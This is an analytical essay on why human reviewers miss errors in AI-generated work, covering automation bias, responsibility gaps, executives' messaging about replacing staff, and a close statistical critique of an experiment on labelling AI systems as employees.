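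Paying a reviewer also can't give her knowledge she lacks. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong table cell, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules on what counts as a company's emissions. For errors like these, d is low however much the reviewer cares and however long she looks. The same is true of the budget if nobody told the manager that the licence had been cancelled. She couldn't really have caught these errors, though an organisation that lists her as the reviewer may assume she could.

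People who had just seen three wrong figures checked the next seven about as well as people who had seen three right ones. This counts against the idea that first impressions determine how well people review, but three figures may be too few to form a strong impression. In another experiment that Romeo and Conti discuss, by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors.

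Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance. A week before the task, 1,230 participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate overall, although sceptics rejected more of the correct figures. This fits the idea that overtrust causes missed errors. But the researchers couldn't assign attitudes, so sceptics may have been more careful in ways the survey didn't measure.

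### Is overtrust the only cause?

Overtrust doesn't seem to be the only reason reviewers miss errors. Skitka's students underestimated their monitoring aid but still followed it. Romeo and Conti found several more cases that overtrust doesn't easily explain, and concluded that trust alone doesn't fully account for automation bias.

In a study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated diagnostic advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but they still relied on it. Küper and colleagues measured trust among 223 dermatologists and found that it explained at most 24.1% of the variation in how far they relied on an AI system. That is a large share for one attitude, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Other causes can't account for all of the rest, because some of it must be noise from measuring trust imperfectly with a questionnaire.

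The review also finds that mentally demanding tasks, heavy workloads and outputs that are hard to verify increase reliance on wrong advice, which suggests that c matters as well as p. Expertise gives some protection. When an automated reading of a heart trace was wrong, the accuracy of doctors training in cardiology fell from about 85% to 42%, and that of other doctors fell from 86% to 27%. In a study of 9,000 people by Horowitz and Kahn, those who knew a moderate amount about AI over-relied on it most, while those who knew very little tended to avoid it.

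Three of the 35 studies in the review found no automation bias. Their participants, who included police officers and mental health practitioners, mostly accepted advice that matched what they already thought and resisted advice that didn't. If this pattern is general, reviewers' prior opinions matter more than their trust in the machine. Romeo and Conti reply that prior opinion can't explain people like Gaube's radiologists, who followed advice they rated poorly. Romeo and Conti still count trust among the main causes, along with task complexity. This reading seems fair, and it means that correcting people's beliefs about an AI system's accuracy would prevent some missed errors but leave many others.

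### Responsibility without authority

Sharing responsibility for a decision reduces L for each person who shares it. Suppose two managers must both sign the budget, each feels half responsible for errors, and a check takes one minute. With the earlier figures, a check by either manager would save the organisation 1.44 minutes on average, so it is worth doing. But each manager expects to save only 0.72 minutes of her own time, so neither checks, although a single manager who felt fully responsible would. A manager who treats an AI employee as answerable for its drafts could skip a worthwhile check for a similar reason.

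Telling people that they are responsible may not be enough to make them check more thoroughly. In a study of 93 people choosing job candidates with an AI dashboard, Kupfer and colleagues found that emphasising responsibility had no significant effect on how thoroughly participants checked, but telling them that the AI could make errors did make them check more. This is one small experiment, but it agrees with the cockpit studies, in which imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference.

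Reviewers may also lack the power to act on what they find. Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), imagined a computer consultant that gathers data through its user, works out a solution and offers it for acceptance. The user remains responsible for the outcome and in principle has the authority to override the machine. In practice she can only accept or reject its solution, and rejecting it may be too risky if she could be wrong. Woods called this a double-bind, and expected users either to always reject the machine's output or to give up responsibility for the decision. By contrast, someone who refers a problem to a human specialist generally hands over both responsibility and authority.

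Woods argued from a hypothetical system, though he noted that researchers had observed the same double-bind with earlier decision aids and industrial automation. He also worried that people might lose the expertise needed to recognise a wrong answer, or never acquire it, if the machine did the work they would have learned from. One programmer interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now generated everything.

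The checking rule omits the double bind because it assumes that a reviewer who finds an error will correct it. Suppose the manager has checked a payment and is 70% sure that the AI system's recommendation is wrong. If she overrides it and is mistaken, she expects to spend 100 minutes explaining herself. If she approves it and the system was wrong, she expects to spend only 30, because everyone else relied on the system too. She therefore expects to spend an average of 30 minutes explaining herself if she overrides and 21 if she approves, so she approves a payment that she thinks is probably wrong.

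## What do staff do when they believe AI is meant to replace them?

A manager who expects an AI system to take her job may check its output less carefully, because she has less to lose from a budget error that surfaces after she leaves, or more carefully, because each error she finds is an argument for keeping her. There is little evidence on which reaction is more common, and most of it comes from leaders' public statements, one survey, and an experiment that measured what managers intended to do.

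### What leaders have written

In February 2026, Jack Dorsey explained in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* why the company was shrinking from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. He wrote that a much smaller team with AI tools "can do more and do it better". He wanted AI at the core of how Block makes decisions and manages risk, and planned a model to "fully orchestrate the company's operations". He added that a company of Block's new size had no excuse for being slow.

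Dorsey doesn't mention who will check what these tools produce. An employee who takes him at his word might conclude that the tools need little checking, and that anyone who stops to check is holding things up. Each employee may also have more to check. Block forecast a gross profit of $12.2 billion for 2026, up from $10.36 billion, so gross profit per employee would rise from about $1 million to about $2 million. If the number of decisions that need a check grows with the business, each person's share would nearly double. But Dorsey was writing for investors, and Block could have strict internal review rules that he had no reason to describe to them.

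In a public post about Block's layoffs, Dorsey praised "smaller and flatter teams" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The company has since proposed a more specific structure, described in Torniai's *Intelligence Over Hierarchy*, in which "Directly Responsible Individuals" own outcomes for a set period and there is no permanent layer of middle managers. This specifies who answers for a bad outcome, but not who reviews an AI system's output before it takes effect, which a middle manager would have done in many companies.

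In a letter to Fiverr's staff in April 2025, Micha Kaufman warned them about their jobs and argued that hiring made no sense until they had learned to do more with what they had. In an interview with Fortune (2025), he called the letter a wake-up call to a company of around 1,000 employees. His approach puts more of the burden on staff, because they still produce the work, so presumably still answer for it, and have to produce more of it.

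Later that year Kaufman announced 250 layoffs, about 30% of the staff, according to Engadget's *Fiverr is laying off 250 employees to become an 'AI-first company'* (2025). He said he wanted a smaller team with far fewer layers of management. In an article published in April 2026, De Neve and colleagues held Kaufman up as an example of augmentation but didn't mention the layoffs. An employee who had read his letter as a warning of replacement would have predicted what happened more accurately than one who hadn't.

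Luis von Ahn, who runs the language-learning company Duolingo, told employees in an April 2025 memo that his AI plan wasn't about replacing them and would remove bottlenecks so that they could do more (reproduced in BusinessGhana's *Duolingo will replace contract workers with AI*). But he also wrote that Duolingo would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle, that a team could hire only if it couldn't automate more of its work, and that managers would consider employees' use of AI in performance reviews.

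Von Ahn was unusually direct in saying that he would rather move quickly and take "occasional small hits on quality" than wait until the technology was perfect. An employee deciding whether to spend three minutes on a check therefore expects to lose less if an error gets through, because the chief executive has already accepted some errors. Her use of AI, however, counts towards her performance review.

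After heavy criticism, von Ahn wrote in May that he saw AI as a tool for working faster "at the same or better level of quality" and that Duolingo was hiring at the same speed as before (Fortune, 2025). In August he admitted that the memo had lacked context and insisted that the company had never laid off full-time employees (Coacci, 2025, *Duolingo CEO admits his controversial AI memo ‘did not give enough context’*). If that is true, he kept his promise to employees, but he had made none to contractors. An employee who had read both statements would know that her job was probably safe but might not know which standard of quality applied to her work.

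De Neve and colleagues report that Greg Case of Aon, a professional services firm with 60,000 employees, has committed the company to training people to work with AI instead of replacing them. He has a stronger record to support this promise. During the Covid-19 pandemic he pledged that there would be no redundancies, and top executives took temporary pay cuts to fund the pledge. Staff can judge his promise by what he did when protecting jobs was costly. However, Aon's chief administrative officer, Lisa Stevens, said in 2025 that AI would displace only people unwilling to learn it. That could make nervous employees reluctant to reject AI output too often, in case they seem unwilling.

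### What 1,294 desk workers believed

In a January 2026 survey, De Neve and colleagues asked 1,294 staff from 19 industries to choose their organisation's ultimate motivation for using AI from three answers. About 62% chose augmenting employees' capabilities, 34% chose automating work and reducing costs, and 4% chose unsure.

81% of senior leaders believed AI was meant for augmentation, compared with 53% of staff who manage nobody. Beliefs also differed by industry. In some, such as retail and professional services, between 40% and 50% of employees suspected that AI was meant for automation.

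Employees who chose automation did not necessarily expect to be replaced. The full answer was that the organisation wanted to automate work and reduce costs, "possibly by reducing headcount or avoiding new hiring". An employee could choose it because she expected her company to hire fewer people next year. Yet De Neve, Hancock and Niederhoffer, in *The automation trap*, a brochure based on the same survey, describe half the employees in retail and professional services as believing that their company is using AI to eliminate their jobs.

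The survey also asked about job loss, and about 60% of respondents expressed some concern, including 32% whose concern was moderate or high. Only 34% had named automation as their employer's main aim, so at least 26% of all respondents worried about losing jobs to AI without having named it. They may have thought that their employer would cut jobs despite meaning well, or that a competitor would put their employer out of business. A leader who convinces staff that the aim is augmentation may therefore leave many of them just as worried.

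De Neve and colleagues report that employees who suspected AI was meant to replace them were the most likely to produce workslop, which is AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance the recipient needs. They don't report how large the difference was. Employees who saw AI as augmenting their work had 32% lower intent to leave than those who saw it as automating their work, and described themselves as more engaged with AI and better at collaborating.

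Workslop is relevant to human review because the person who sends it is usually the first who could have checked the AI's output, and has passed it on anyway. It's an imperfect measure of missed errors, though, because a vague report counts as workslop even if all its figures are right, and a thorough, useful budget that mistakenly includes one cancelled licence probably doesn't.

### Does the belief cause the bad work?

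De Neve and colleagues argue that believing AI is meant to replace them leads staff to produce workslop. In their account, staff who sense a threat to their jobs resist AI, layoffs damage morale, and the overstretched people who remain use AI to fill the gaps. The survey is consistent with this account, but it measured beliefs and behaviour at the same time and can't show which came first. The workslop could also have caused the suspicion, since an employee who lets an AI system do most of her job, and sends on whatever it produces, might reasonably conclude that the company could manage without her.

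Poor management could also cause both the suspicion and the workslop. Suppose 500 of a company's 1,000 employees have bad managers, who explain nothing and set impossible deadlines. Half of these employees suspect that AI is meant to replace them, and 40% produce workslop. Among the 500 with good managers, 20% suspect this and 10% produce workslop. Suppose also that suspicion has no effect on workslop, so employees with the same kind of manager produce it at the same rate whether or not they are suspicious. Across the company, 110 of the 350 suspicious employees (31%) would still produce workslop, compared with 140 of the 650 others (22%). Researchers surveying the company would find that suspicious employees were nearly one and a half times as likely to produce workslop, but persuading them that their jobs were safe would not reduce it.

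There is some sign of this in the data. BetterUp, the coaching company where Niederhoffer is chief scientist, used the survey in *How CHROs lead AI change through communication*, a guide for heads of human resources. The guide reports that employees who felt more positive about their leaders by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much people differ) had 46% higher odds of believing that their organisation was using AI for augmentation. Employees who like their leaders may well interpret those leaders' plans generously and also take more care over their own work.

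The guide's opening page describes those higher odds as "46% more likely", which makes the link sound much stronger than it is. If 62% of employees believe in augmentation, the odds are 62 to 38. A 46% increase in those odds would raise the share to about 70%, while a 46% increase in likelihood would raise it to about 91%.

Employees also reported their own workslop, and those who didn't notice that their work was poor couldn't report it. Employees who resent their employer may be more willing to admit to poor work, so suspicious employees could appear to produce more workslop even if their work was no worse.

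BetterUp has a commercial interest in the result. Its guide tells employers that leadership determines how employees perceive AI, and ends by inviting them to request a product demonstration. Block and Aon are both coaching customers of BetterUp, though De Neve and colleagues disclose this and state that none of them has worked directly with either company. These interests are a reason to be careful with the causal claims, though they don't make the survey's percentages wrong. The brochure, for example, tells companies that chasing short-term savings is "triggering a six-phase performance decline", but De Neve and colleagues concede that companies adopted AI too recently for long-run data on outcomes to exist.

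### What managers did after hearing about job losses

An experiment can avoid the problem of poor management by randomly assigning what people hear. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, recruited about 2,000 managers, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom, and showed each manager one of three two-minute videos. One covered evidence that AI displaces workers, another covered evidence that it raises productivity, and a neutral one gave general facts about AI companies. The managers then answered questions about their plans for AI and staffing.

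Managers who saw the job-loss video were 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations less inclined to adopt AI in their teams or advocate for it in their organisations than managers who saw the neutral video. About two in three scored below the neutral group's average, compared with the half or so expected if the video had made no difference. This is a large effect for two minutes of information, and it can't be explained by bad managers, because managers were assigned to the videos at random.

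The job-loss video also reduced managers' plans to hire, by about 0.2 standard deviations. On average, these managers planned for less AI and less hiring, although learning that AI can replace staff might have been expected to make them want more AI. Their willingness to argue for hiring and against layoffs didn't change.

The productivity video had no significant effect on average. Over 70% of the managers had felt positive about AI before watching, so they may have had little to learn from it. Among managers whose teams rarely used AI, the video did increase willingness to advocate for it, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Only 13% of managers had initially expected AI mainly to displace labour, so many of them probably didn't already believe the job-loss video's message.

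Managers who had seen the job-loss video rated AI's benefits lower and its risks higher. Merritt and colleagues calculate that the two changes in belief account about equally for managers' lower enthusiasm for AI. But the loss of enthusiasm may have come first. The managers reported their beliefs after the video, in the same questionnaire as their plans, so a manager who had just turned against AI might have rated its benefits lower for that reason.

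The experiment supports the part of De Neve and colleagues' account in which a threat to jobs leads staff to resist AI. It doesn't test the next part, in which resistance leads to poor work, because none of the managers reviewed anything. Merritt and colleagues also measured stated intentions within minutes of the video, so some of the managers may have changed their minds later.

The video's message also differed from Dorsey's and Kaufman's. It described effects across the economy, and its viewers were managers, who may be the ones deciding whether to replace others. An employee whose chief executive has announced that AI will do her job has a more personal reason to react, but she may have less freedom to do so, since she usually can't choose whether her team uses AI.

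### Carelessness or closer scrutiny?

The checking rule allows for either reaction. In the earlier example, a check was worth 1.44 minutes per line to a manager who thought 2% of the lines were wrong and each missed error would lose her 120 minutes. Suppose she now expects to lose her job and sees a one-in-four chance of still being there when an error surfaces. Her expected loss from each missed error falls to 30 minutes. If she also now thinks 5% of the lines are wrong, a check is worth 0.9 minutes per line to her, so she checks less than before even though she trusts the AI system less.

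Now suppose that finding an error also helps her show that the company still needs her, and that she values this as much as an hour of her time. A check is then worth 2.7 minutes, and she checks more than she did before the threat. The numbers are invented, but they show how much her checking depends on whether anyone notices what she finds. She has a reason to search if the company records corrections and credits her with them. Otherwise, fixing the draft makes the AI system look better, which she wants to avoid.

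A laboratory experiment described in Fast Company gives some support to the view that staff become careless. People competing against robots put in less effort once the robots became very good at the task. They rated the robots as more competent but liked them less, and spoke more disparagingly about their own work. Reviewing is different from competing, because a reviewer can succeed by finding a single mistake, even if the machine is faster than she is. The laboratory evidence on effort is also mixed, since in another experiment the threat of replacement by a robot made no difference to how hard people worked.

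*When Trust is Zero Sum*, a philosophical paper from 2024, offers a reason to expect closer scrutiny. If a doctor and a computer program recommend incompatible treatments, relying on one means not relying on the other, and the paper describes the party whose advice is set aside as suffering a kind of dishonour. Even a worker who keeps her job may end up with a smaller share of her employer's trust, so on this view she has an interest in showing where the system is wrong. The paper acknowledges that trust isn't always a contest, since people can sometimes combine conflicting advice. A reviewer who works that way would have less reason to look for faults.

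A threatened reviewer who resists the AI system could still review badly. In Beck and colleagues' emissions task, people who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. In an experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), some workers learned that a human resources specialist could see how far they relied on AI recommendations in a categorisation task. They followed the recommendations about 26% of the time, compared with 30.5% among workers whose reliance was hidden, and got fewer answers right, although the specialist could also see their accuracy. These workers were protecting their image and nobody had threatened to replace them, but an employee who rejects sound output to prove her independence could make her work worse in the same way.

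Reviewing AI output may feel like a demotion. Professionals interviewed for *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) feared becoming "AI babysitters" or "button-pushers" whose expertise no longer mattered. One wanted to remain "a true expert, not an AI's sidekick". Someone who feels this way might check every line to prove her expertise, or might do as little as possible because she finds the job humiliating. The interviews show that these professionals have this fear, but not how it affects their work.

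An employee who feels threatened could also find an error and leave it in. If the licence fee goes through and the finance director hears about it, the AI system looks bad, and she loses little as long as nobody can tell that she noticed. An experiment that counted only corrected errors would wrongly record this as inattention. None of the research above measures how often this happens.

### The missing experiment

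As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned reviewers to hear either that AI will replace staff or that it will help them, and then counted the errors each group caught. Wiles and colleagues come closest with their budget experiment, but they compared an AI tool with an AI employee and didn't tell anyone that their job was at risk. It is therefore unknown whether replacement framing makes review better or worse.

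What an organisation tells staff about AI can affect their work even when the AI stays the same. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* reports a field experiment at a company that used AI to give employees feedback on their performance. The AI's feedback could make employees more productive, but telling them that it came from an AI reduced their productivity. This finding about disclosure and productivity is a reason to test what staff do when they believe AI is meant to replace them, but it can't be used to predict the result.

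The experiment would not have to be very large. If reviewers normally catch half of planted errors and a replacement message reduces this to 40%, a study with one planted error per person would need nearly 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic's test of approval prompts had more people than that in total. Researchers would also need to count how often each group rejected sound work, and to ask people privately which errors they had noticed, to distinguish those who missed an error from those who noticed it but didn't report it.

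Making the threat believable would be harder. Someone recruited online for a 20-minute task has no job to lose at the company in the story. Real employees do, but few companies would agree to tell a random half of their staff that AI was going to replace them, and the two halves would soon talk to each other. It would be more practical for a company that already plants errors in its review work to track detection rates before and after a real announcement about AI and jobs. It could then compare affected teams with unaffected ones, though the affected teams might differ in other ways and might have lost some of their best reviewers.

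## Does calling an AI system an employee weaken review?

Calling an AI system an employee doesn't seem to weaken review for most managers. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers who read that an AI employee had drafted the documents caught about as many planted errors as those who read that an AI tool had. However, the AI employee description appears to have made review worse among managers whose own firms already list AI agents on their org charts. The study is better known for this second result, and several accounts mention only that one, though Krass gives both in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy.

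### How the experiment worked

Emma Wiles, who studies AI and work at Boston University, came across the practice at a conference in October 2025. Two human resources executives there said that treating AI agents as real employees made their companies more productive, according to Infobae's *Apenas empezamos a comprender los riesgos del uso de la IA* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times article. Wiles designed the study with three researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on adopting AI.

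The survey covered 1,261 managers who reviewed budgets or job descriptions at least once a quarter. About a week later, 857 of them returned for the experiment, and the researchers analysed the 813 who passed an attention check. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the study's public registration, dates the experiment to 9–16 January 2026. A March draft of the paper says January 2025, which must be an error because Boston University cleared the study only in December 2025.

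The managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents and flag anything that looked wrong. Finance managers reviewed budgets and human resources managers reviewed job descriptions. All three groups saw the same drafts, which were attributed to an AI tool for one group, the AI employee ALEX-3 for another and a human employee called Alex for the third.

Wiles and colleagues scored each manager with a measure called F1, which combines two others. Recall is the manager's detection rate, and precision is the share of her flags that marked real errors. The formula is

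F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the budgets contain 20 errors. A manager who flags ten lines, eight of them correctly, has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4. A colleague who flags 40 lines, 16 of them correctly, has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.8. Both have an F1 score of 0.53, even though the manager missed twelve errors and the colleague missed four. That difference would matter a great deal to a firm where one missed error is expensive.

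Even in the AI tool group, experienced managers working under time pressure caught only 41% of the errors on average, and about 70% of their flags were right. The scores cover only 713 people, because the researchers left out those who submitted no review. Anyone who flagged nothing has no F1 score either, so the measure leaves out the most extreme rubber-stamping.

### No effect on average

The AI employee group's average F1 score was 0.003 below the tool group's 0.48. The true fall could be somewhat larger, but the data are hard to reconcile with an average fall of more than about 0.04, or 8%.

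The researchers also asked whether managers wanted someone else to review the documents again. Nearly everyone said yes when they had nothing to lose by asking, so a second question put reward tickets at stake. A manager who asked for another review gained three tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if she had caught more. In the tool group, 46% asked for another review. The share was two percentage points higher when the AI was described as an employee, a difference well within what chance would produce.

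Finally, managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and their organisation's leaders. When the AI system was described as an employee, managers gave it about three more points on average and themselves one or two fewer. Neither difference is significant at the usual 5% level.

One explanation for these null results is that a paragraph of text is a weak treatment. Afterwards, nearly a quarter of the tool group couldn't correctly say who had drafted the documents. Wiles and colleagues instead favour the explanation that most of the managers had never worked anywhere that treated AI as staff. A manager told that ALEX-3 is her direct report may take that as a fanciful name for a piece of software.

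### Managers whose firms list AI agents on their charts

To test that explanation, the researchers looked separately at managers who had said their firms list AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart (23% of those surveyed). The table shows the estimated changes when drafts were attributed to an AI employee instead of an AI tool.

| Managers at firms with AI agents on their charts | Drafts from an AI tool | Change with an AI employee |
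|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | down 0.07 |
| Planted errors caught | 37% | down 7 points |
| Asked for another review despite the price | 50% | up 22 points |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | down 9 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | up 8 points |

At other firms, none of these figures moved by more than about three points.

This pattern looks more like a loss of effort than overtrust. A manager who trusted ALEX-3 more would presumably feel more confident about signing off and see less need for a second reviewer. These managers asked for a second reviewer more often and reported no more confidence. Their precision also seems to have fallen, by about eight points, along with their recall. A manager who trusted the drafts more would flag only the clearest errors, so precision would rise. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*,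 Wiles also interprets the pattern as a loss of effort, describing the managers' attitude as "it's already not my job".

Wiles thinks that the managers who asked for another review were passing the work along, and the newest version of the paper compares this to the game of hot potato. Asking may also have been sensible, because it was the better choice for anyone who had caught fewer than half of the errors, as the typical manager had. Describing the AI as an employee also raised the share of managers who made the right choice, given their own score, by about 17 percentage points, so some of those who asked probably knew that they had checked badly.

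A second review might make up for the weaker first one. Suppose second reviewers catch 40% of the errors that managers miss. Out of 100 errors, managers at these firms would miss 63 with an AI tool. Half of those would go to a second reviewer, who would catch about 13, leaving 50. With an AI employee, managers would miss 70, but 72% of those would go to a second reviewer, who would catch about 20, also leaving 50. The firm would get the same result but pay for more second reviews. If second reviewers catch only 20%, perhaps because they assume the manager has already checked properly, 57 errors get through with the tool and 60 with the AI employee. Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't observe any second review, so nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

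### Felt and enforceable responsibility

Wiles and colleagues attribute the result to a shift in who feels responsible. A manager who drafts a budget with a tool regards the draft as her own work and expects to check it as she would a spreadsheet. If ALEX-3 drafted it, she sees herself as supervising someone else's work, and any mistake seems to be ALEX-3's. Wiles gives the example of people who call a spreadsheet Steve for so long that they might start to believe Steve made the mistake.

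Nobody can hold Steve to account. A firm can retrain a careless employee, withhold a bonus or dismiss him, but these measures don't work on software. One manager told the researchers that his firm wouldn't give the AI a poor performance review, but that a mistake was still "on the technology". Krass describes a firm where people respond to errors by asking why Kevin, the firm's AI agent, made a mistake. Wiles and colleagues call the difference between felt and enforceable responsibility an "accountability wedge". Under the checking rule, the manager expects to bear less of the loss from a missed error, while the loss to the firm stays the same.

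*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats the same problem as a business risk. AI agents can't bear legal liability or lose a reputation, so a firm takes on more risk itself when it gives them work that somebody must answer for. Philosophers had already called this the responsibility gap when writing about machines that learn and act in ways their makers can't predict.

The account assumes that enforceable responsibility stays with a person everyone can identify, which may be too optimistic. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes a Wharton School survey of more than 1,000 business leaders. About a quarter would hold the employee using the AI responsible for a serious mistake, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. Around 10% blamed the vendor, and about as many weren't sure. If a manager feels that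 an error isn't her responsibility, her firm may never have decided who is responsible.

Wiles and colleagues also draw on a distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, which is the right to make a decision, and real authority, which is effective control over it. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. The manager who signs Heath Ledger's payment packets has formal authority over every invoice. If she signs the packets without opening them, the agent's recommendations determine which invoices the firm pays, and she has given up real authority. Woods's imagined user lost control of decisions because overriding the computer was too risky, whereas this manager could override the agent quite safely if she opened the packets.

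The label matters only at some firms, the researchers argue, because people take a category seriously once their organisation has built it into its formal structure. At a firm with no AI agents on its organisation chart, "AI employee" is an empty phrase. Where an agent has a place on the chart, a set of duties and a supervisor, the phrase describes an arrangement that the manager has already adapted to.

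The evidence for this account is weaker than the evidence that behaviour changed. Managers divided the responsibility after reviewing the documents. A manager who had rushed the review might have assigned more blame to ALEX-3 as an excuse, in which case poor review would have caused the shift in responsibility.

### What happened with a human employee

Results from the group who read about a human employee called Alex help to show that managers didn't, on average, review a subordinate's work less carefully than their own. The group's F1 score was almost identical to the tool group's, and about as many asked for another review.

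At firms with AI agents on their organisation charts, managers told about the human Alex scored about five points higher than the tool group, while those told about the AI employee, ALEX-3, scored seven points lower. The managers told about the human Alex were also about 14 points less likely than the tool group to ask for another review. (This difference is described as close to zero in the draft's text, but its chart shows 14 points.) Both estimates for the human employee are imprecise, but the large contrast with the AI employee counts against the idea that having a subordinate is enough to make these managers careless.

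The managers' answers about responsibility fit the researchers' account. At these firms, managers told about the human Alex took about six points more responsibility than the tool group and reviewed better, while those told about ALEX-3 took nine points less and reviewed worse. The answers fit less well at other firms, where managers told about the human Alex took about six points less responsibility than the tool group but reviewed almost as well.

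However, the descriptions differed in more than the word "employee". Managers read that the human Alex was a recent hire from another company, which is a good reason to check his work closely. ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, whereas the manager had only recently started using the AI tool. Someone might check ALEX-3's work less closely because it had apparently performed acceptably for six months, regardless of what it was called.

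### How solid is the result?

About 23% of 813 people is roughly 190, or a little over 60 in each of the three groups. The rise in requests for another review therefore amounts to about 14 managers. The F1 result is based on even fewer people, perhaps 55 per group.

The draft's charts show 90% confidence intervals, which make the estimates look more certain than the usual 95% intervals would. Judging by the published standard errors, a 95% interval for the fall in F1 would run from almost zero to about 13 points. A small study is also more likely to reach statistical significance when chance has exaggerated the effect, so the true fall, if there is one, is probably smaller than seven points.

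The researchers' method may also exaggerate the effect. Their main analysis doesn't directly compare the tool group with the AI employee group inside firms with AI on their charts. It combines the tool and human groups to estimate how working at such a firm affects performance, and the human group did well there. A rough reconstruction from the published estimates suggests that a direct comparison would give a fall of five or six points. Combining the groups also affects a further test in the draft, which uses the human employee as the baseline to check that the effect is specific to AI. For the difference between firms with and without AI on their charts, this test is the main calculation rearranged, so it gives exactly the same numbers and adds no independent support.

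This finding is more convincing if the researchers planned to split the managers this way before they saw the results, because people who try enough splits will eventually find one that looks interesting. The public part of Bedard's registration lists the outcomes but doesn't mention organisation charts, and the full analysis plan isn't public. Ragnar Heil, a technologist who wrote in November 2026 about the newest version of the paper by Wiles and colleagues, says the split was not their primary pre-registered one.

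The draft reports results split four ways, by charts, daily use of AI, technology industry and firm size. If the label had no effect on anyone, four independent tests would give at least one difference in F1 as strong as the reported one about 12% of the time, which is too often to be confident that the difference is real. For requests for another review, the same calculation gives less than 2%. Counting self-assigned responsibility as an outcome too brings the total to a dozen tests, but the chance of a result that strong is still only about 5%. The rise in requests for another review is therefore much better supported than the fall in errors caught, although the fall gets most of the attention. The difference in responsibility between the two kinds of firm is significant only at the 10% level.

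Even if the effect is real, the charts may not cause it. Wiles and colleagues assigned the descriptions at random, but they couldn't assign managers to firms. Among managers whose firms list AI agents, 31% worked at firms with more than 10,000 staff, compared with 17% of other managers. Those whose firms list AI agents were also more often middle managers than directors or executives, and 71% had a boss who encouraged them to use AI, compared with 53% of the others. Any of these differences might make a manager respond to the label.

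The researchers checked some alternative explanations. Managers who used AI daily didn't show the pattern, and neither did those in the technology industry or at firms with more than 1,000 staff. Calling the AI an employee shifted less responsibility to it at these larger firms than at smaller ones. Firm size and enthusiasm for AI are therefore unlikely explanations, but the draft doesn't report a similar check for seniority or encouragement from a boss.

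### Why accounts give 16%, 17% or 18%

All three percentages describe managers whose firms list AI agents on their organisation charts. MIT IDE's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026), an abstract for a talk in April, gives a 16% fall in "error catching". This is the fall in F1 (0.069) divided by its starting value (0.44), so it also reflects false alarms. HeadTopics' *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？*, a Japanese report on the newest version of the paper, gives 17%.

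The 18% figure comes from BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, which summarises a Harvard Business Review article and reports that managers "identified 18% fewer errors". None of these accounts explains the discrepancy. BCG may have used recall, the natural measure of errors identified. In the March draft, recall fell by 0.071 from 0.37, or about 19%, so a small revision to the analysis could produce 18%.

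Leaving out whom the figure applies to matters far more than the difference between 16% and 18%. BCG's summary mentions a study of more than 1,200 managers and gives the 18% figure without saying that it applies to fewer than a quarter of them. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, an article for MIT Technology Review, likewise writes that "people caught 18% fewer errors". Across all the managers in the experiment, the share of errors caught fell by less than 1%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

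BCG's accounts also don't clearly separate the survey from the experiment. BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) reports that managers were 13% more likely to be uncertain about their professional identity when leaders framed AI as people. In the March draft, the evidence on professional identity is a correlation from the survey. It could arise because insecure managers notice such talk more, or because firms that talk this way also make other unsettling changes. One manager told the researchers that putting AI on the org chart was a good way to make people feel replaceable, but in the experiment, reading about an AI employee didn't make managers more worried about their jobs.

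### How common are AI employees?

If the label matters only where a firm has made it official, its potential harm depends on how many firms do so. The 23% figure comes from managers whom a research firm recruited in two professions, so it may not hold for companies in general. The practice has prominent supporters. The bank BNY Mellon has described "digital employees" that work on its payments team, and Amazon markets "intelligent teammates" for customer service. O'Donnell reports that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released tools for managing teams of AI agents since April 2026, and explicitly advertise many of them as digital colleagues.

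*Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?* (Clark, 2026) cites an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that 40% of companies with at least $1 billion in revenue use AI agents widely, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share has stayed at 22%. A company can use agents widely without calling them staff, but in a 2025 study by MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG, 76% of executives said they saw such AI more as a coworker than as a tool (cited in Fortune, 2026).

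Some firms describe AI as both a teammate and a tool. Among managers whose firms list AI agents on their organisation charts, 51% said their firm presents AI as a teammate and 76% said it presents AI as a tool, so at least 27% said both. Managers at these firms were also somewhat more likely than other managers to say that they review AI-generated content more thoroughly. In the experiment's tool group, however, they caught 37% of the errors, while managers at other firms caught 42%.

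Kropp, Bedard and colleagues explain that leaders hope the label will make AI feel less foreign to staff, or show investors and customers that the company is ambitious. The first hope has some support, since the AI employee description raised the share of managers who would be comfortable managing an AI employee from 58% to about 69%. It didn't make them keener to adopt AI, but about 90% of the tool group already wanted to, so there was little room for an increase. A firm with reluctant staff might see more benefit.

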